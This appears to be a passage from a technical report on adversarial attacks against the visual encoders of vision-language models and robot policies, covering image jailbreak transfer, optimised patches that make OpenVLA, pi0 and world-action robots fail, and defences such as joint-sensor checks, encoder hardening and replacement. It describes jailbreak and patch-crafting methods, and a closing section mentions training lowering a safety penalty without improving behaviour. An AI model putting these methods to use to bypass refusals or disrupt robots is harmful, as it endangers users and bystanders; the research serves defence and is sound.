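Gupta and colleagues argue that image jailbreaks behave like internal attacks, even though they start from pixels. The language model's ordinary input is text, while an image reaches it as numbers from a connecting network that is different in every system. They compared how pairs of models represented the same 100 pictures just after the connecting network, and found that no pair had similar representations. They then computed jailbreaks directly on the numbers entering the language model, bypassing the encoder and the connecting network, and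 these jailbreaks did transfer to other models.

Attacks on commercial models still work, although this account alone might suggest that the connecting network would stop them. This is probably because they aim for the embedding of an ordinary picture, such as one of a cat. Connecting networks may differ between systems, but each system has been trained to give the usual answer for that embedding. The same reasoning applies to a different encoder if it also gives the altered picture an embedding close to that of a cat picture.

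An attacker attempting a jailbreak has no such picture to aim for, because no ordinary photograph makes a language model abandon its refusals. The attacker has to find an unusual embedding that happens to produce the desired response in one particular downstream system. Training makes different systems respond similarly to pictures of cats, but nothing in training makes them respond similarly to an embedding that no ordinary picture produces.

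This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image to work for many requests, which is harder than changing one description, and they didn't use techniques like random cropping. They explicitly don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. Gupta and colleagues point to research suggesting that different models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. If that is right, attacks that now work on only one system may start to transfer. An attacker might also get around the lack of transfer by making a picture resemble written instructions, which would change what the model says by changing what it perceives.

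### What comes from freezing, publication and sharing

The three properties contribute to the two kinds of transfer in different ways. The table considers what happens when a developer gives up one of them and keeps the other two:

| Change | Shared-encoder transfer | Surrogate transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the encoder regularly, but publish each version and let others use it | The attacker can compute a new image for each version | The attacker never needed the exact weights |
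| Keep the encoder secret | The attacker can't compute gradients on it | The attacker can use other public encoders |
| Use an encoder that no other product has | An attack on it reaches only one product | The attack can still work if the encoder resembles a public one |

Publishing encoder weights contributes most to the attacks described here, because it allows exact attacks on the published encoder and gives attackers a surrogate for attacking secret ones. A company can avoid exact attacks by keeping its own weights secret, but it can't remove the surrogates. CLIP has been public since 2021, and attackers would still have their copies if every developer stopped publishing.

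How far a single attack on perception spreads depends on what systems share. For jailbreaks, results from Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a shared encoder helps an attacker little unless the rest of the system is also nearly identical.

Freezing contributes the least to transfer itself. In these experiments, attacks prepared on public encoders worked on several successive versions of black-box commercial models. Freezing mainly helps an attacker reuse successful pictures. The attacker has to test the prepared pictures on a secret system first, but can keep using the ones that work for as long as the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues note that providers update their models, so success rates measured on one version may not hold for the next.

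## Attacks on robots through their visual encoders

Unlike a vision-language model, which answers a question about a picture and stops, a robot policy receives a new camera image several times a second and moves after each one. A wrong embedding therefore leads to a wrong movement, which changes the next image. A patch that an attacker leaves in the camera's view also corrupts every image until someone removes it.

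### From camera frame to movement

OpenVLA takes one 224-by-224-pixel image and a written instruction. *OpenVLA* describes how the policy joins the embeddings from two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, and passes them through a connecting network to Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights. The language model then outputs seven tokens that describe one movement: three for where the gripper goes, three for how it turns, and one for opening or closing it.

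Each token selects one of 256 steps across the range of movements common in the training data. If that range were 4 cm for sideways movement, each step would be about 0.16 mm, and a token 64 steps too high would move the gripper 1 cm too far. OpenVLA runs about six times a second on a consumer graphics card, and a patch could cause such an error on each run.

The errors matter more if they all point the same way. Suppose a gripper should stay at height 0, and at every step the policy corrects a fifth of the error it perceives:

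h_next = h − 0.2 · (h + e)

Here h is the gripper's true height in centimetres and e is the error in its perceived height. If e varies randomly from frame to frame, with a typical size of 3 cm, the errors partly cancel out and the gripper is typically about 1 cm off. If a patch makes the gripper look 3 cm too high in every frame, the gripper sinks until it is 3 cm too low. It covers most of that distance in ten steps, which takes OpenVLA less than two seconds.

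A real robot may not recover as easily as this formula suggests. If it has already dropped a cup or pushed it out of reach, seeing correctly again may not help.

### A patch computed from the victim's own encoder

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, EDPA, that requires access to a policy's encoders and some images from its tasks, but not the weights of its language model. EDPA computes a patch that pushes the image's embeddings away from their original values and changes how well they match the words of the instruction. The patch covers 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image.

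They tested it on three open policies: OpenVLA, its faster successor OpenVLA-OFT, and π0, which has a different design. None of these is a clear example of a frozen encoder. OpenVLA's developers trained its encoder along with the rest of the policy, and OpenVLA-OFT builds on the result. But the weights stayed the same during the attack, and the attacker had access to them.

All tests took place in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The groups test spatial relations, different objects, different goals and long sequences of actions. The table gives average success rates over the four groups:

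| Policy | No patch | Random noise patch | EDPA, from the victim's encoder | EDPA, from the base model's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75% | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 86% | 35% | 70% |
| π0 | 85% | 81% | 54% | 76% |

In the last column, the attacker has only the general-purpose model that the victim's developers turned into the LIBERO version. A patch computed from that model still does more harm than random noise, but much less than one computed from the victim's weights. Having images of the right task matters less than having the right weights. Patches that Xu and colleagues computed on the spatial tasks alone made OpenVLA fail every attempt at the other three kinds of task.

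OpenVLA-OFT and π0 each use a second camera on the robot's wrist, which may help them resist the attack. To test them, the researchers pasted a separate patch into each camera's image, a combination that no single sticker in a real room would produce.

The patches tended to look like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders have overfitted to the arm, because it appears in nearly every training image and fills much of the frame.

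### A patch carried over from OpenVLA to its relatives

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, gave the attacker a whole policy, OpenVLA, as a surrogate, but only the public names of the victim models. The victims were one OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four LIBERO groups, four others trained on one group each, and π0. The attacker therefore had encoders related to the victims' fine-tuned ones, but not the fine-tuned encoders themselves. In one comparison, a linear function of the surrogate's visual features explained about 65% of the variation in a victim's.

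UPA-RFAS combines several objectives. One pushes the embeddings away from their original values, another makes the language model attend to the patch, and a third makes the patch resemble words for actions and directions but differ from the actual instruction. Training also moves, rotates and skews the patch at random so that the attack doesn't depend on one position.

Lu, Yu and colleagues computed one patch on a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO's long tasks, and another on a version trained on recordings of real robots. They tried both in the simulator, again at 5% of the image:

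| Victim | No patch | Best earlier attack, simulator images | UPA-RFAS, simulator images | UPA-RFAS, real-robot images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all groups | 98% | 41% | 6% | 40% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group | 97% | 61% | 44% | 62% |
| π0 | 92% | 89% | 86% | 84% |

The results for π0 are weak. It lost six to eight points, not much more than the roughly five points it lost to random noise in the tests by Xu and colleagues, so much of the drop may come from the patch covering part of the scene. Lu, Yu and colleagues don't report results for a random patch in these transfer tests.

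They also tried the patch on a physical robot, with three attempts at each of three tasks. The robot failed every time, wherever they put the patch. They describe this test as qualitative and give no success rate for the robot without the patch.

### TAPDreamer: only a public encoder

In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked world action models, a newer kind of robot policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as the robot moves. These policies reuse a public encoder originally built to compress video so that a decoder can rebuild it. Of the three experiments, this one is closest to this report's subject, because the attacker and the victim have the same encoder weights and the attacker needs nothing from the policy.

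The attacker takes six frames from public recordings of one task and adjusts a patch 500 times to move the encoder's output as far as possible. The attacker must also know how the policy scales and arranges its camera images. The patch covers about 6.5% of the input, always in the same corner, and the researchers used one patch for all the tasks and policies in each simulator. RoboTwin, the second simulator, has 50 tasks for two-armed robots:

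| Policy | Simulator | No patch | Random patch | TAPDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | LIBERO | 98% | 81% | 0% |
| DreamWAM, without predicted frames | LIBERO | 98% | 85% | 1% |
| DreamWAM, with predicted frames | LIBERO | 98% | 86% | 1% |
| FastWAM | RoboTwin | 91% | 79% | 0% |
| Motus | RoboTwin | 87% | 82% | 11% |

A patch in one corner can disrupt the encoder's representation of the whole scene because the attention layer spreads the patch's effect. The share of the change in the encoder's activations that lay outside the patch's area rose from less than 1% before that layer to about 71% after it. With a random patch, the share stayed near 1%. Restoring the attention layer's normal output removed about two-thirds of the change in the robot's movements.

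The patch also changed the embeddings in nearly the same way across scenes. Lu, Jiang and colleagues averaged the change over 12 images from the source task and compared the average with the change in 36 images from other tasks. The median cosine similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.37 between the unpatched embeddings of different tasks. This resembles the constant error in the gripper example. The patch pushed FastWAM's movements downwards, made it lift less and made it tend to open its gripper, although the attack did not specify any movement.

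After the patch was removed, FastWAM's commands shifted back towards closing the gripper in the next round of planning. Some tasks still succeeded after the patch had corrupted 20 rounds, but in others the robot had already dropped or misplaced the object.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues also report tests in which a physical robot arm, an SO-101, had to put a banana in a bowl. Over 50 attempts per condition, FastWAM's success rate fell from 92% to 0%, and DreamWAM's fell from 80% to 20% with the patch made for FastWAM. However, the paper's ethics statement says that all experiments took place in simulation and altered the model's input images. Until the researchers explain this contradiction, the robot results are weaker evidence than the simulated ones.

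### How much of the damage needs the policy

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail seems to gain little from having access to the policy. Xu and colleagues compared EDPA with two earlier attacks, UADA and UPA, that calculate gradients through all of OpenVLA. OpenVLA's success rate was 3% under each of the earlier attacks and 0% under EDPA.

The experiments by Lu, Yu and colleagues point the same way. They removed one part of UPA-RFAS at a time and tried the resulting patches on OpenVLA-OFT, using the images of real robots:

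| Version of the attack | Success rate of the victim |
|---|---|
| No attack | 97% |
| Complete attack | 62% |
| Without the objective that draws the language model's attention | 63% |
| Without the objective that matches the patch to action words | 64% |
| Without the objective that moves the embeddings | 86% |

Most of the damage comes from moving the embeddings, which requires only the encoder and the connecting network. The attention objective, which requires the language model, adds about one point. The two smaller objectives might partly substitute for each other, but the researchers don't report a version that removes both.

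Access to the policy probably matters more to an attacker who wants a particular wrong movement, such as swinging the arm towards a person. EDPA and TAPDreamer only push embeddings away from their original values, and the policy determines what the robot then does. Two policies can respond differently to the same unusual embedding, which would make steering the robot harder, as the results on image jailbreaks suggest.

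A patch's ability to make a robot fail depends most on how closely the attacker's encoder matches the victim's. TAPDreamer's patches transferred between policies that reuse a public encoder. Patches computed on OpenVLA worked fairly well on its descendants and poorly on π0. Lu, Jiang and colleagues tried UPA-RFAS and UADA patches on FastWAM, which uses a different type of encoder. FastWAM's success rate was about 76% with these patches, compared with 81% with a random patch. The experiments differ in patch size, policy and training data, so they give only a rough ordering of transfer by encoder similarity.

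### Retraining the encoder to ignore patches

Xu and colleagues also tested a defence that further trains OpenVLA's encoder, but no other part of the model, while an attack runs against it. At each step, the program updates an EDPA patch and then adjusts the encoder so that its embedding of a patched image is close to the original encoder's embedding of the unpatched image. A second objective keeps the embeddings of ordinary images close to their original values. The program replaces the patch with fresh noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern.

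| Patch | OpenVLA's success, original encoder | OpenVLA's success, retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 73% |
| Random noise | 53% | 73% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34% |
| UPA | 3% | 39% |
| UADA | 3% | 22% |

Retraining the encoder lowers the success rate on ordinary images by about 1.5 percentage points and makes random noise harmless, but the robot still fails about two-thirds of the time under EDPA. The benefit is concentrated in the easier tasks, with success under EDPA reaching 61% on the spatial tasks but only 9% on the long ones.

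Xu and colleagues don't say whether they computed new patches against the retrained encoder. If the patches came from the original encoder, these figures measure how well old patches work on the new weights, and an attacker who obtained the new weights could probably do better.

This kind of retraining is compatible with the safety argument for freezing, because it never uses the robot's score.

### Checking vision against the joints

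A robot has a source of information that a sticker can't alter. Sensors in its joints measure the position of the arm, which engineers call proprioception. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use it to check the encoder. The check goes as follows:

1. Read the joint angles and use a 3D model of the robot to calculate where its wrist and gripper are.
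2. Use the camera's known position to work out which squares of the image should contain them.
3. Compare each square's embedding with typical embeddings of the robot and of the background, collected beforehand from clean images.
4. Turn the results into weights that add up to 1, with the highest weights on the squares that look most like the robot.
5. Calculate how far those weights lie from where the robot should be.

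The score in step 5 is

D = √(Σₖ πₖ · dₖ²)

where πₖ is the weight on square k and dₖ is that square's distance from the nearest square that should contain the robot. If all the weight is in the right place, D is 0. If a patch eight squares away attracts a tenth of the weight, D is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5.

When D exceeds a threshold, the program uses gradients to find which squares contributed most, excluding those where the robot should be. It then blocks the encoder's attention to these squares, a few at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the program reaches a limit. This method does not require retraining the policy.

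Wang, Li and Xu set the threshold without using any attacks, by adding random noise patches to clean images. The check then flagged 98% of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 94% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. For OpenVLA, at six frames a second, that would be a false alarm about every ten seconds. The false alarms hardly affected the robot's work, as average success rates in LIBERO show:

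| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, with the check | π0, no defence | π0, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% | 92% | 92% |
| EDPA | 0% | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 63% | 76% | 92% |
| VLA-Hijack, which hides the real arm from the encoder | 2% | 62% | 21% | 89% |
| A second robot arm in the picture | 4% | 60% | 45% | 83% |

As the last row shows, an attacker may not need the weights. Adding an ordinary-looking second arm to the image was almost as harmful to OpenVLA as an optimised patch, which supports the suspicion that these encoders rely too much on the arm's appearance. It also fooled detectors that check only for odd textures or unusual embeddings. The best of five such detectors scored an attacked OpenVLA frame higher than a clean one 78% of the time, compared with 97% for the joint check.

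The researchers also tested the check on a physical WidowX arm that ran OpenVLA and had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and in 5 of 20 with a UPA patch. With the check, it succeeded in 16 of 20 patched attempts, and the check detected all 20 attacks. UPA needs access to the whole policy, so this result is stronger evidence that patches in general are dangerous than that public encoders are.

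Wang, Li and Xu let the attacker adapt. They added a penalty to UADA, either for disturbing the embeddings of the real arm or for raising D. With a small penalty, the patches still disrupted the robot, but the check caught them. With a large one, they evaded the check but did about as little harm as random noise. These results are encouraging, but they cover one attack on one policy in one group of tasks. Someone starting from a different attack might evade the check while doing more harm.

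The defence's designers acknowledge that its joint check would miss an attack that changes how the robot perceives an object but not how it perceives its own arm. Such an attack could, for example, make the robot confuse which of two bottles holds the cleaning fluid. The designers argue that these attacks would need more knowledge of the particular task and would transfer less well.

The check needs joint sensors the attacker can't reach and a camera that stays in its calibrated position. A camera knocked a few degrees out of line raises D much as an attack does, which could help with maintenance but would also cause false alarms. Each alarm requires gradient calculations through the encoder on 16 noisy copies of the image, plus another pass each time the program blocks more squares. Meanwhile, the robot has to wait or act on an unchecked image.

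### How far the results carry over to real robots

Most of these figures come from LIBERO, where the researchers paste the patch directly into the camera image. A printed patch would look different as lighting, distance and viewing angle changed, and people or objects would sometimes cover it. Patches trained with random movement and rotation should cope better than TAPDreamer's. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues moved their patch to another corner without recomputing it, FastWAM's success rate recovered to 93–95%. A patch computed for the new corner reduced it to zero again, so the attacker needs to know in advance where the patch will appear.

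Patch size matters just as much. FastWAM's task success rate was 4% when TAPDreamer's patch covered 4.0% of the image, but 66% when it covered 3.4%. With UPA-RFAS patches computed from images of real robots, the OpenVLA-OFT models' success rate was 80% when the patch covered 3% of the image and 21% when it covered 10%. A small sticker at the edge of a wide camera view might have very little effect.

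The results also depend on which version of a policy the researchers test. Patches that Xu and colleagues computed on the spatial tasks cut π0's success rate to 70% on the object tasks and 57% on the goal tasks. When Wang, Li and Xu ran the same attack, also with patches from the spatial tasks, π0 succeeded 95% and 94% of the time, about as often as without a patch. Their copy of π0 succeeded on 85% of the long tasks without a patch, compared with 59% for Xu and colleagues' copy, so the two teams were probably attacking quite different weights.

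All the policies in these experiments are open research models, and several are derived from OpenVLA. The researchers counted failed tasks, including harmless failures such as a robot hovering over a bowl without picking it up. None of the figures measures how often a patch makes a robot hit something or hurt someone.

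## Whether changing the encoder stops old attacks

Changing the encoder does not always stop attacks prepared on the old one. Old attacks often survive fine-tuning, and they can survive complete retraining on the same data. Switching to a very different encoder stops many of them, but an attacker who can get the new weights can compute new ones. The earlier estimate of an attack's cost per use was based on the assumption that each new encoder stops every old attack. People who object to freezing assume the same when they argue that a moving target is harder to hit.

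### How long an attack lasts

Suppose an operator, meaning whoever runs the system, updates its encoder once a month. Let s be the survival rate, the chance that an attack that works before an update still works after it. A new attack works in its first month, has a chance s of working in the second and s² in the third, and so on. On average it lasts

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s) months

| Survival rate at each update | Average life | Chance of surviving 12 updates |
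|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 months | almost none |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 10 months | 28% |
| 0.99 | 100 months | 89% |

Monthly encoder updates are a strong defence if s, the chance that a perturbation still works after an update, is 0.1, and a weak one if s is 0.9. An attacker who spends $2,000 on a perturbation and uses it 500 times a month pays $4 a use if it works for only one month. When s is 0.9, the perturbation works for ten months on average, which reduces the cost to 40 cents a use.

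The formula assumes that every attack has the same chance of surviving each update, which can make updates look more effective than they are. Suppose half of an attacker's pictures survive every update and the other half fail at the first one. An operator who measured survival at the first update would find s = 0.5 and expect attacks to last two months, but half of the pictures would work indefinitely. Something like this could happen if an operator repeatedly fine-tunes the same public encoder, because every version keeps much of the original.

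### Fine-tuning

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, studied image classifiers built from public networks. The developer copies a public "teacher" network, replaces its last layer, and trains this "student" on a new task while keeping some of the copied layers frozen. To make the student mistake one picture for another, an attacker who has only the teacher alters the first picture until its internal representation at the last frozen layer resembles that of the second.

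They built each student with whichever amount of freezing made it most accurate:

| Student's task | Layers kept frozen | Student gives the attacker's chosen answer | Student gives any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Recognising irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Recognising flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

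Retraining every layer seems to have stopped nearly all the targeted attacks, but the student models also differed in task, teacher and perturbation budget, so freezing doesn't explain the whole difference. Many untargeted attacks still worked, even against the flower classifier. They worked almost as often against the traffic-sign classifier as against the classifiers with 15 frozen layers, though targeted attacks on it worked much less often.

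An attack's success depends on which layer it targets. Against the face classifier, attacks aimed at layer 13 or deeper succeeded at least 88% of the time, while those aimed at layer 10 or shallower succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. When a standard attack targeted the teacher's own answers instead, fewer than 0.3% of the altered pictures fooled any student, because students inherit the teacher's internal representation but not its categories.

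Retraining can also reduce accuracy. With 90 training pictures per person, the face classifier was 98.6% accurate when only its last layer was trainable and 75.9% accurate when all layers were. For traffic signs, however, which look little like the teacher's training pictures, retraining all layers raised accuracy from 62.5% to 94.4%. An operator with a specialised task and plenty of data therefore has reasons to fine-tune anyway, while one with little data may have to choose between accuracy and resistance to old attacks.

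Attackers can also plan for fine-tuning. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how far each layer's weights moved during fine-tuning and found that the early layers moved least. Early layers detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any visual task. Their attack, L4A, therefore looks for one perturbation δ that makes the first layer's output f₁ as large as possible:

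maximise the average of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² over many pictures x, with |δᵢ| ≤ 0.05

The perturbation, δ, is limited to about 13/255. It fills the later layers with false signals, whatever the developer has trained them to do. The strongest version also averages over random noise of varying brightness and contrast, so that δ doesn't depend on the kind of photograph in the original training data.

Ban and Dong computed perturbations on three public encoders and tested them on versions fine-tuned for ten tasks. The table gives the average share of altered pictures that the fine-tuned models got wrong, including pictures they would have got wrong anyway:

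| Public encoder | 2016 universal attack | L4A, strongest version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55% | 78% |
| ResNet-101 | 44% | 72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55% | 95% |

The averages include cases where the attack mostly failed. The ResNet-101 model fine-tuned to read house numbers, for example, got only 11% of the altered pictures wrong. Still, the results show that an attack's success on the original encoder is a poor guide to its success after fine-tuning. On ResNet-101's original task, the 2016 attack caused errors on 88% of pictures and a simpler version of L4A caused errors on 37%. After fine-tuning for other tasks, the rate fell to 44% for the 2016 attack and rose to 67% for the L4A version.

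More fine-tuning didn't always help either. On one task, the model correctly classified 55% of altered pictures after five passes through the training data. By the nineteenth pass, its accuracy on ordinary pictures had risen by 1.6 percentage points, but its accuracy on altered ones had fallen to 29%.

These networks are small by current standards, and recent evidence is limited. Lei and colleagues also tested their generator, which steers pictures towards a chosen embedding, on encoders that the victim had fine-tuned along with the classifier. The attack remained highly effective, which they attribute to how little the encoder's weights changed. This contrasts with the 1.1% for the flower classifier. One likely reason is that their victims fine-tuned on STL-10, whose everyday categories are close to those the encoders had already seen, whereas the flower classifier had to learn 102 kinds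 of flower. Results for robot policies fall in between. A patch computed on OpenVLA's base model still did a lot of damage after the model was fine-tuned, though less than one computed on the final weights.

### Fine-tuning to resist attacks

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the encoder to suit the new task, and those changes may be unrelated to the weakness an attacker exploits. An operator can instead use adversarial training, which trains the encoder on altered pictures.

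*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) first tested simpler defences on a traffic-sign classifier, using L4A and AdvEncoder perturbations with a budget of 10/255. When only the classifier on top of the encoder was adversarially trained, the attacks succeeded more than half of the time on average, because the attacker still had the exact encoder. Training a new encoder to imitate the old one's outputs did no better. Deleting weights hardly weakened the attacks until at least 60% of the weights were gone, and by then accuracy on unattacked images had dropped by nearly 30%.

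Their own method, Gen-AF, trains the encoder too. It works in two stages:

1. Train the whole model on altered pictures, changing the encoder's weights much more slowly than the classifier's. A second objective keeps the distances between altered pictures' features similar to those between the originals.
2. Measure how much each layer contributes to resisting attacks. Freeze the layers that matter most and retrain the least important 20% on ordinary pictures to recover accuracy.

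A low encoder learning rate is important in stage 1 because larger changes can destroy what the encoder has learned. In one test, the model reached 78% accuracy at a rate of 0.0001, but only 56% at 0.001 and 25% at 0.01.

Averaged over six tasks and ten encoders trained on ImageNet, the hardened models classified 81% of ordinary pictures correctly and 71% of those with an AdvEncoder perturbation. The drop ranged from 3 to 18 percentage points across encoders. The comparison with unhardened models is less convincing because those models may have been poorly trained. For one encoder, accuracy on ordinary animal pictures rose from 60% to 91% after hardening, although hardening usually lowers it.

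The attackers in these tests had the public encoder but not the hardened weights, so the results measure how well old attacks survive. An attacker with the hardened weights could probably do better. Small changes to an encoder can stop many old attacks if the operator trains it specifically against them, but larger changes made for another purpose may not.

### Replacing a leaked encoder

In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) considered a company whose secret classifier leaks from its server. The company trains a new version from scratch with the same design and task data, but adds unrelated pictures to each category to make the versions differ. For example, one version might learn to put stop signs in the "cat" category, while another puts a different traffic sign there.

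Attacks computed on the leaked version succeeded 97.2% of the time against that version and 86.6% of the time against its replacement. The replacement's weights are all new, but both versions learned the same task from nearly the same pictures. The ratio of the two success rates gives a survival rate of about 0.89. If the company replaced its classifier every month and the survival rate stayed the same, an attack would last about nine months.

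Shan and colleagues therefore use the leaked version to detect attacks. Their system, Neo, runs each picture through both versions and takes the label y that the new one gives. It then calculates

D = ℓ_new(x, y) − ℓ_leaked(x, y)

where ℓ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a version assigns to y. An attack tends to fit the leaked version unusually well. If the leaked version gives y a probability of 99.99% and the new one gives it 25%, D is about 1.4. For an ordinary picture, with probabilities of, say, 95% and 90%, D is only 0.05. Neo flags any picture for which D exceeds a threshold.

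After one leak, Neo caught at least 99.3% of the attacks that fooled the new version, while flagging 5% of ordinary pictures. After several leaks, an attacker can design one picture to fool all the leaked versions at once, which makes it fit each version less closely. With seven leaked versions, Neo's detection rate on one set of pictures fell to 81%. Shan and colleagues count a replacement as successful if attacks work no more than 20% of the time, and by that standard Neo withstood about 7 to 11 leaks. Attacks designed to evade Neo usually reduced the number of leaks it withstood by less than one, but an attacker who trained their own variants of the leaked versions reduced it by up to 1.7.

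The false alarms would be a problem for a robot, because a 5% rate at OpenVLA's six frames a second means one about every three seconds. Neo also has to run every leaked version, which raised the time per picture from 13 to 91 milliseconds after seven leaks. Neo compares label probabilities, so a system that outputs movements or sentences would need a different comparison.

Neo depends on the new version staying secret and on attackers having no similar public model. That rules out the common case of a company that replaces one public encoder with another. The company can't count on the attacker failing to notice, either. Wang and colleagues found a way to identify a student's teacher with ten pictures per candidate. If only the last layer is trainable, the student's output is

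S(x) = W · T(x) + B

where T(x) is the teacher's representation of picture x, and W and B are the student's own weights. For each candidate teacher, they computed pictures that make T(x) zero. If the guess is right, the student outputs only B, whose values are nearly equal, whereas ordinary outputs vary widely. The method identified the right teacher for all seven students tested and could even tell two releases of Google's InceptionV3 apart. It fails if the student has retrained the copied layers.

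Hardening the replacement encoder with adversarial training may not help as much as an operator would expect. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on 36 adversarially trained network designs transferred significantly better than those computed on ordinary networks, including to other adversarially trained networks. If a hardened encoder leaks, attacks computed on it could therefore work against a hardened replacement more often than tests on ordinary encoders would suggest.

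### When the new encoder is very different

Old attacks work much less well when the replacement encoder was trained differently. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey, two programs that people use to alter their photographs before posting them online. The alterations are meant to stop a company that collects these photographs for face recognition from recognising the same people in new, unaltered ones. The systems tested use a fixed encoder to convert every photograph into an embedding, then give a new photograph the name attached to the nearest stored embedding.

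An April 2021 version of Fawkes worked perfectly against the encoder it was designed to fool and also against several older ones. It failed against MagFace, a newer face encoder, and against a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the fine-tuned CLIP. Neither encoder's developers had trained it to resist these programs.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary photographs. They computed perturbations on four leading image classifiers from around 2015 and tested them on models from later years. The attack worked well on models of the same period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

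The researchers attribute the company's advantage to the order in which the two sides act. Someone who posts an altered photograph can't change it after a company has copied it, but the company can wait for a better encoder and apply it to the photographs it already has. It can also train on photographs altered by the same programs. When the researchers did this, the error rate for people who used the programs fell from between 55% and 77% to the rate for the average person. Training against a fixed set of alterations is much easier than training against an attacker who can respond.

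An attacker who alters a picture just before sending it can adapt to the encoder the operator has already chosen. Replacing the encoder is therefore most useful against attacks that are already in place, such as a printed patch on a wall or a stock of prepared pictures. Attackers who adapt can still use an old encoder such as CLIP to prepare new pictures, even after old perturbations have stopped working.

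The tests on commercial models give a rough idea of how well attacks survive real updates. When Wang, Ma and colleagues reran the 2025 attack, it succeeded 68% of the time against GPT-4o and 23% against GPT-5.4. If they used the same altered pictures for both, at most about a third of those that fooled GPT-4o can also have fooled GPT-5.4. But the attack's success rate didn't fall between Claude 4.6 and 4.7. These figures also reflect updates to the whole system, which may or may not have included the encoder.

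### Choosing an encoder at random

An operator could also keep several encoders in service and choose one at random for each picture. Suppose there are two, A and B, and the attacker has one perturbation that always fools A but never B, and another that does the reverse. Either one works half of the time. But if a single perturbation fools both encoders on 80% of pictures, it works 80% of the time, and the random choice makes no difference.

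Changing the encoder helps less when the old and new encoders share more weaknesses, and similar models share many. In experiments by Shan and colleagues, attacks computed on one version of a model succeeded 97.2% of the time against that version and 86.6% of the time against the next. If an operator chose between the two versions at random, the attacks would still succeed about 92% of the time.

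An attacker who has copies of all the encoders can also look for a shared weakness directly, by averaging over them as X-Transfer does. The weighted-sum encoder from earlier shows why this works even if the encoders have nothing in common. Suppose there are several such encoders with unrelated weights, and the attacker, with a budget of 4/255, moves each pixel value in the direction that suits most of them:

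| Encoders the operator chooses from | Rise in each encoder's output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36 |
| 2 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 0.23 |

The output for an unaltered image is typically about 0.22 in size, so the attacker can roughly double it even with 64 encoders. With two unrelated encoders, half the weights have the same sign in both, which is enough for a rise of 1.18. Real encoders have more in common than these, which makes the attack easier.

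The same averaging works against an operator who randomly resizes or shifts each picture. The attacker calculates the gradient for many random versions of the picture and follows the average, as the robot attackers did when they moved and rotated their patches during training. Randomness makes any single gradient unreliable, but defences that depend on hiding or distorting gradients have a poor record. Shan and colleagues write that attackers got past seven such defences by estimating the gradients.

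Defenders have tried to reduce the overlap by training models to have different weaknesses. Shan and colleagues tested three such methods, one of which also varied the network design, as sources of replacement models. Each withstood fewer than two leaks on average, and their models were 68% to 72% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 79% for Neo's.

Random choice has another drawback if the attacker can try more than once. A picture that works half of the time has a 75% chance of working at least once in two attempts and a 97% chance in five. If a robot chooses an encoder at random for every frame, a patch would mislead it about half of the time. In the gripper example, where a patch made the gripper seem 3 cm too high, the gripper would sink by about 1.5 cm on average instead of 3 cm.

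The operator can make better use of both encoders by running them on every picture and comparing their answers. A perturbation that fools only one produces a disagreement, which the operator can investigate. This takes more computing time, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reduced it by running a robust face encoder only when the more accurate one was unsure, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures. The people trying to evade recognition in their study had already posted their photographs and could no longer change them. An attacker who can still adapt might aim for a wrong answer that the accurate encoder gives with high confidence, so that the robust one doesn't run.

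### Updates the agent can't influence

An operator can make any of these changes without letting the agent's training alter its perception. The operator can train a replacement encoder separately, on pictures the agent didn't choose and with an objective that ignores the agent's score, then install it and freeze it. The update process also needs protection, since someone could poison the training data.

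The harder problem is that the rest of the system depends on the old embeddings. For instance, a hard-wired cost may no longer penalise a broken robot arm with a new encoder. Retraining the downstream system on the agent's score to fix this would bring back the risk that training lowers the penalty without improving the agent's behaviour.

The operator can avoid most of this by training the new encoder to reproduce the old embeddings while ignoring known perturbations, as Xu and colleagues did with OpenVLA's encoder.

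An encoder trained this way will probably resemble the old one in other respects, so attacks that weren't in the training data may still work. A very different encoder would stop more of them, but the operator would have to rebuild and retest more of the system. For a language model that describes pictures, that may mean retraining a connecting network on captions. If a robot's safety rules refer to particular embeddings, someone would have to recheck each rule.

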